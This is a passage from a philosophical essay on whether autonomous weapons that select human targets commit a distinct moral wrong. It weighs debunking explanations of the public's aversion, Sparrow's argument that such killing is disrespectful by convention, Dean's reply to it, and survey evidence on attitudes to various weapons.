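One response to the inconsistency is to give up the intuition. In a 2016 reply to Sparrow, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory" and conclude that it can't support a moral difference. If they are right, and using torpedoes isn't wrong in itself, then using the drone at the hut isn't wrong just because the program chose the victims.

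This response is reasonable for anyone who is more confident about torpedoes than about the drone. But many people feel strongly about the drone and have no considered view of torpedoes. They have no obvious reason to base their view of the drone on a weapon they have never thought about.

People who hold the intuition could extend it to the older weapons instead of giving it up. Sparrow suggests that comparing landmines and homemade bombs with autonomous weapons might make people more uneasy about the familiar weapons rather than less uneasy about the new ones. Someone who learns how the Harpy works, for example, might conclude that they should have objected to it all along.

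The usual objection to this response is that it would disarm ships and bases. The Strategist points out that requiring a human to approve each attack would effectively ban the Phalanx and C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. But the response leads to a ban only if everything wrong in itself should be illegal, and people may accept a slight wrong that saves a ship's crew.

Extending the intuition to mines also implies that autonomous weapons do not introduce a new kind of wrong, so campaigners would need some other reason to ban them while allowing torpedoes. They could argue that autonomous drones may kill far more people in far more places, but that objection depends on the drones' consequences.

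The remaining response is to narrow the intuition to machines that classify and select people. This is consistent with accepting all five older weapons, and it probably comes closest to what people mean when they object to a machine deciding to kill. Someone with this narrower intuition could also welcome a machine that decides *not* to kill, such as the hypothetical homing missile in the essay for ICRAC, which turns away if it detects people near its target. The author says that this missile would in effect be deciding whether to kill, but a person has already chosen the target, and the missile can only spare people it would otherwise have killed.

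However, narrowing the intuition makes it consistent without showing that it is correct. The gun that fires at any warm body doesn't classify people, so the narrower objection doesn't apply to it, even though it is more dangerous to the farmer than the drone. Someone defending the intuition can condemn the gun for killing indiscriminately, as governments condemned mines, but must still explain why selecting people is a separate wrong when it also makes a weapon safer for civilians. The arguments about dignity and missing intentions are attempts to explain this, but neither clearly succeeds.

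Sparrow suggests that the moral difference between a robot and a torpedo could rest on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but people agree that it is deeply disrespectful, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies and over time. If most people see being killed by a robot as being treated like vermin, then sending a robot expresses a disrespect that firing a torpedo does not, even if the two weapons work in much the same way.

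But a wrong that depends on convention can disappear. Sparrow accepts that if campaigners fail to get a ban, people may get used to autonomous weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines, and his argument would then no longer hold. He thinks their outrage is more likely to grow. Still, on his argument, using the drone is wrong because of what people take it to mean, which is a weaker claim than that machine killing is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it.

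None of the surveys described so far asked the same people about both mines and autonomous weapons, so they don't show which of these responses people choose when they notice the inconsistency. In the experiment by Allison, Herzog and Sukin, Americans preferred ordinary conventional strikes to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That ranking didn't include mines or autonomous weapons.

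A simple experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would explain to half the participants how the Phalanx, the Harpy and a mine work, ask whether using each one is wrong in itself, and then ask the same about the drone at the hut. The other half would answer the same questions with the drone first. If learning about the older weapons makes people more tolerant of the drone, they are giving up the intuition. If considering the drone first makes them harsher about the Phalanx, they are extending it. If the order makes no difference, and people condemn the drone much more than the mine even when both kill the same five insurgents and the same farmer, they probably already have the narrower intuition.

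## Can the intuition be explained away?

A consistent intuition can still be mistaken. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus worries that such statements may rely on a "Yuck" factor. He considers disgust an unreliable guide to ethics, since people may feel it at harmless things and not at real wrongs. If the aversion to machine killing has a similar cause, it may not be evidence that such killing is wrong.

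### How a debunking argument works

A debunking argument against the intuition has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some process explains why people believe that machine killing is wrong in itself.
2. That process would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore, the fact that they believe it is no evidence that it is true.

Richard Joyce gives an example in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). A man believes that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, then learns that he believes it only because someone slipped him a pill that causes the belief. The belief is still true, but the man should stop being confident in it until he finds better evidence, such as a history book.

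Joyce, and Sharon Street in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), apply this reasoning to evolution. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and have children, whether or not those beliefs were true. Guy Kahane explains in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that such arguments need both a claim about what causes a belief and a claim that this cause doesn't track the truth.

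The second premise can be partly true. How much a feeling should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely she is to have it if machine killing is wrong:

odds after the feeling = odds before × (chance of the feeling if it is wrong ÷ chance of the feeling if it is not).

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that machine killing is wrong in itself. If she would be 90% likely to recoil from it whether or not it is wrong, she learns nothing from her recoil. But if she would be 90% likely to recoil if it is wrong and only 60% likely if it is not, her recoil should raise her estimate from 50% to 60%. A partly unreliable feeling like this is still weak evidence.

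The standard objection to debunking arguments is that they may undermine too many moral beliefs. Evolution also explains why people think pain is bad and parents should feed their children. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have used debunking arguments against particular intuitions, such as the feeling that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. But their own belief that it is better to save five people than one has causes too. Someone who wants to debunk the intuition about machines therefore needs to identify a cause of it that does not also explain most other moral beliefs.

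She must also avoid assuming what she wants to prove. Suppose the program that attacked the hut has no compassion, and people object to it for that reason. She could say that a killer's compassion has nothing to do with whether the killing is wrong, so the objection has an irrelevant cause. But she and her opponents disagree about whether compassion is relevant.

### Films about killer robots

One way to debunk the intuition is to argue that it comes from fiction, and that fiction would portray robots as murderous even if there were nothing wrong with machine killing. The second premise is plausible, because screenwriters make robots murderous to sell tickets, but the first is much harder to support.

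Carpenter and another political scientist, Kevin Young, tested it in an experiment they published in 2018. As they explained in Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If fear of film robots caused the opposition, people reminded of the films first should have been more opposed.

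Overall, neither the reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" had a significant effect. Carpenter had earlier found that including those words in the name of a campaign to ban the weapons did not change support for it. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the keenest fans.

With about 500 people in each half, the experiment would probably have detected a rise in opposition of nine percentage points, but it could easily have missed a rise of three or four. A reminder is also a weak test of how films affect people over a lifetime, because those who have seen *The Terminator* several times may think of it without being reminded, and others may have picked up the idea from jokes and news photographs without ever seeing the film.

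The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons doesn't prove that films cause the opposition, because people who worry about technology may enjoy films about it. The reminder's extra effect on fans is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it. But fans are a minority, and if they were a tenth of the population and films had raised their opposition by 30 percentage points, films would have raised overall opposition by only 3 points.

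Fiction can change political attitudes in other cases. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris report three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action. So the weak results on autonomous weapons aren't simply due to stories generally failing to influence people.

Films do not always teach people to fear machines. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. They asked about four kinds of story: AI gives a country smarter weapons, AI overthrows its creators, AI blurs what it means to be human, and AI becomes a companion or guardian. In all four countries, more people said their thinking had been influenced by the story about smarter weapons than by any other. Bode and colleagues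 classify that story as hopeful. They also point out that the robot in *Terminator 2* protects people, follows orders and uses force with superhuman precision.

When Bode and colleagues asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating autonomous weapons, 57% of Indians, 51% of Americans and 39% of the French said yes, while 51% of the Japanese were unsure. Yet of the 26 countries in the 2018 Ipsos poll, only India had clearly more supporters of these weapons than opponents. If popular culture mainly spread aversion, one would expect more opposition in India, where most people said it had influenced them.

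That comparison is only suggestive, because people may not know what has influenced them. When asked to explain their answers, 42% of American respondents and 76% of Japanese respondents wrote that they didn't know. Bode and colleagues did no statistical tests and say they can't judge how far popular culture affects attitudes to regulation. Many of their respondents worried that bad people would misuse AI, which is different from fearing a machine uprising and isn't obviously a product of fiction.

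### Revulsion at cruel weapons

People recoil from some weapons that have no autonomy, such as poison gas. The aversion to autonomous weapons might be part of that older revulsion, which has spread to anything new and sinister. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) compared several explanations of why people reject particular weapons. It left autonomous weapons to future research, but its results show what a strong aversion to a weapon looks like.

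The researchers surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023. Participants read that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia, and that the American military was considering an attack on a factory making weapons for enemy warships. Each participant saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated their approval of every strike from 1 to 5, and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the enemy, the chance of success and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

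| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of a conventional one | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

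Allison and colleagues call casualties the main influence on support, and 71% of participants said casualties were very important to them. But on this scale, switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval more than switching from some deaths to a massive number. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain the ranking well, because participants thought a conventional strike was about as likely as a chemical one to provoke a serious counterattack.

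The researchers conclude that a weapon's type works as a mental shortcut, bringing to mind how horrific and indiscriminate such weapons usually are. Some of the effect may still come from the results people expect. "A massive amount of" deaths is vague, so people may imagine far more deaths when the weapon is nuclear, or think of the cancers that follow. The strikes were therefore not as closely matched as the two attacks on the hut.

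This shortcut could support a debunking argument. Gas causes agony and drifts towards people nobody meant to hit, so revulsion at gas has a moral basis. If that revulsion spread to the autonomous drone merely because both weapons seem sinister, it would have no such basis, since the drone's missile wounds people in the same way as the pilot's.

But the aversion to autonomous weapons doesn't much resemble the aversion to nuclear ones. Going from some deaths to a massive number lowered approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points, but approval of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. The number of deaths mattered less when the weapon was nuclear, though approval was already so low that it had less room to fall. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by contrast, a modest advantage in accuracy persuaded most people to choose the autonomous drone. Participants in the two experiments answered different questions,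 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most people do not put autonomous weapons in the same class as nuclear bombs.

### Preference for the familiar

New weapons have often shocked people who later got used to them. Allison and colleagues mention that in 1139 a church council called the crossbow "hateful to God" and forbade its use against Christians. Few people today think a crossbow is worse than a sword. If the aversion to autonomous weapons is only a dislike of the new, it should fade too, and it would have arisen whether or not the weapons were wrong.

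Cyber weapons are a problem for this explanation, because they are much newer than bombs but participants liked them at least as much as conventional weapons. People probably think of cyber weapons as bloodless, which suggests that what a weapon does matters more than its novelty. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, the people most likely to follow the news were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others. Following the news doesn't make people familiar with a weapon, but if the aversion came from ignorance, these people would probably feel less of it.

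In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggest ways to check whether people prefer something only because it is the status quo. A similar test here is to imagine that the machine is the familiar option. Suppose that armies have used programs to choose targets for centuries, and an officer now proposes to let young pilots choose instead. The pilots would kill as many of the wrong people as the programs do. If people would recoil from letting a tired 22-year-old choose whom to kill, their present preference for the pilot probably owes a lot to habit. If they would feel relieved that someone was at last going to consider the people being targeted, habit can't be the whole explanation.

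It is hard to know how people in that world would react, because we can't easily set aside the habits of our own. Researchers could get closer to an answer by telling some participants that a country has used autonomous air defences since the 1980s and is thinking of replacing them with human gunners, and telling others the reverse.

### A rule learned from unreliable machines

Most people have used a machine that misheard them, froze or sent them down a closed road. They might conclude from such experiences that nobody should leave anything important to a machine, and then apply that rule even to a machine that works. Cass Sunstein describes this kind of mistake in *Moral Heuristics* (2005), arguing that people treat a moral rule of thumb that usually works as if it were always true.

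Of the five causes, this one has the best support for its first premise, since people do expect the autonomous drone to make more errors than the pilot. When researchers state that the risks are equal, people still mostly choose the pilot, as they would if they were following a rule instead of judging the case. But they would also choose the pilot if they believed that machine killing is wrong in itself, so their choices can't show which explanation is right.

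A defender can reply that the rule is sensible. Suppose manufacturers offer ten new weapons and claim that each will spare five civilians whom pilots would have killed. Nine work as promised, but the tenth has a hidden fault and kills 100 more civilians than pilots would have. An army that trusts every claim kills 55 more civilians than an army that refuses all ten weapons, even though the second army is wrong about nine of them. A rule can be wiser than judging each case when nobody can pick out the faulty weapon in advance and the people vouching for the weapons are also selling them.

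The reply justifies the rule but undermines the intuition behind it. Gun owners learn never to point a gun at anyone, loaded or not, and a careful owner feels uneasy if he points an empty one at a friend. His unease is useful because people are sometimes mistaken about whether a gun is empty, but it doesn't show that pointing an empty gun is wrong in itself. If the aversion to machine killing is like his unease, the objection loses its force once people have good grounds for trusting a particular machine.

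### Bias in favour of humans

Carpenter's phrase "human nationalism" hints at another debunking explanation. People may side with their own species, much as nationalists side with their own country, and object to the program only because it isn't human. Singer and others have long compared such favouritism to racism.

Bigman and Gray's experiments count against the simplest version of this explanation, because participants were less willing to let Colonel Jones decide when he had less capacity to think or feel, although he was just as human. Even then, he scored about one point higher on the five-point scale than the computer did in similar experiments. Either people favor humans somewhat just for being human, or they don't believe that any human could think and feel as little as a computer.

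An imaginary case helps to separate bias in favour of humans from concern about understanding or conscience. Suppose the pilot at the distant base is an intelligent alien who fears death, grieves for her friends and has refused orders to fire in the past. Someone who thinks her choosing the hut as a target is as bad as the program choosing it probably has the bias. But if they find her about as acceptable as a human pilot, they care about understanding or conscience, which she has and the program lacks.

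The second person's aversion would have a cause that may well matter morally. The arguments about whether a killer must understand a death were inconclusive, so a debunker would have to show that understanding is irrelevant rather than just assert it.

### Debunking trust in machines

Defenders of the intuition can use debunking arguments too, because people's trust in machines also has causes that may have nothing to do with whether it is warranted. An officer may trust a targeting program because its output looks precise, or because he is tired and it gives him an answer. Companies that sell autonomous weapons have an interest in calling them humane. If *Terminator 2* can make viewers believe in a robot that never hits the wrong person, that belief is no better founded than fear based on the first film.

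Fiction also influences some supporters of military AI. According to Reynolds (2023), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has used the *Terminator* films to think about military competition with China and Russia. Reynolds notes that such references encourage people to imagine an enemy that has Terminators when their own side does not. This gives them a reason to build the machines, so the films that supposedly make the public irrational about such machines can also encourage support for them.

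If debunking arguments discredit both the aversion to machine killing and the trust in machines, neither side can use its feelings as support. The people who object to machine killing then lose more than their opponents, because evidence about accuracy can settle how much to trust a machine's aim but not whether a person should make the decision.

### Disrespect by convention

Sparrow's argument that machine killing is disrespectful by convention could hold even if the intuition were explained away. Raising a middle finger is an insult only because people treat it as one, and learning how the gesture began doesn't change that. Sending a machine to kill people could likewise be disrespectful because people see it that way, whatever the origin of their view.

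Sparrow points to the public's hostility to autonomous weapons as evidence that the convention exists. He takes this hostility as a sign that most people believe sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for the value of that person's life. If so, an officer who sends one expresses contempt even if he feels none.

This would explain how two strikes with the same missile can differ morally. Sparrow points out that the commander who sends the autonomous drone uses the whole drone, including its program, as his weapon, rather than firing a missile himself. The insult lies in choosing that weapon. Sparrow objects to using autonomous weapons rather than to their effects, so he also rejects the complaint that it is too early to ban them because nobody has seen how well they work.

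One weakness in Sparrow's argument is that it depends on reading the public's hostility as a belief that the weapons insult their victims. People can find a weapon unethical without believing this, and most Americans in the larger survey by Rosendorf and colleagues saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of killing.

It is also unclear whose conventions count. If Americans regard machine killing as an insult but the villagers near the hut do not, it is hard to see how the strike insults the villagers. They might prefer the machine because it is safer. Sparrow discusses a similar claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. He answers that a choice between two threats to one's life is hardly free, so it can't justify carrying out either threat. That is a good reason not to treat the preference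 as consent, but it doesn't show that the villagers feel insulted.

In 2022 the philosopher Richard Dean replied that Sparrow has found a real but weak reason against the weapons. He agrees that ignoring other people's conventions can be disrespectful even when the conventions have no deeper justification. Suppose a nation at war believes that copper contaminates the soul and begs its enemy not to use copper bullets. If other bullets work equally well, the enemy has some reason to use them. But Dean thinks this reason is easily outweighed if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering.

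Dean distinguishes respect for conventions from a more basic respect for persons, which many philosophers regard as the foundation of our duties to one another. Where touching a stranger with the left hand is rude, you should normally avoid it, but you should still use both hands to pull a stranger from a burning car, because saving her life shows her a more important kind of respect. He concludes that conventional respect doesn't obviously outweigh saving lives or defending people against an unjust attack.

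He also considers a convention that deserves no weight at all, in which a nation asks its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent because it considers only them worthy opponents. The wish to die only at human hands may look uncomfortably like that request if it is a bias in favour of our own species, but not if it comes from a belief that a killer should understand what a death means.

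Dean may underrate how strong some conventions are. Customs decide what counts as mutilating a corpse, but few people would allow soldiers to mutilate one for a modest military advantage. Being killed by a machine seems closer to mutilation than to being touched with the wrong hand. The strength of the reason against machine killing probably depends on how grave an insult people take it to be, and there is little evidence on that so far.

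A weak reason can decide a case when there is no reason on the other side. If the program and the pilot would kill the same six people, at the same cost and with the same risk to everyone else, then a small insult is enough to make the pilot the better choice. If the program would spare the farmer, Dean's reply applies. Most participants in *Algorithmic Aversion?* chose this way, though there is no sign that they were thinking about conventions.

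### Appeals to the public conscience

Campaigners who invoke the Martens Clause present public opposition as a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons. How debunking arguments affect this appeal depends on what the opposition is supposed to show. If it is meant as evidence that machine killing is wrong in itself, it is only as reliable as the process that produced it. Its origins matter less if it is meant as evidence of a convention about respect, but then it must be widespread and concern respect.

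By that standard, the polls are weaker evidence than they look. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, only about 40% of everyone asked both opposed autonomous weapons and said that letting machines kill crosses a moral line. Dean makes a similar calculation and adds that nobody has established how many people must share a revulsion before others have a duty to respect it.

Bode and colleagues also question how far public opinion can support the claim that autonomous weapons go against the clause, because so many of their respondents answered "I don't know." A person can object to a weapon on moral grounds without understanding how it works, but her objection carries less weight if she would drop it on learning that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than a pilot.

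A lawyer who wanted to rely on the public conscience would therefore need a different kind of poll. Pollsters would tell people how accurate the weapon is, check that they believe it, and ask whether using it would wrong the people it kills. They would also include people in the countries where armies are likely to use the weapon, since those people have the most at stake and have rarely been asked.
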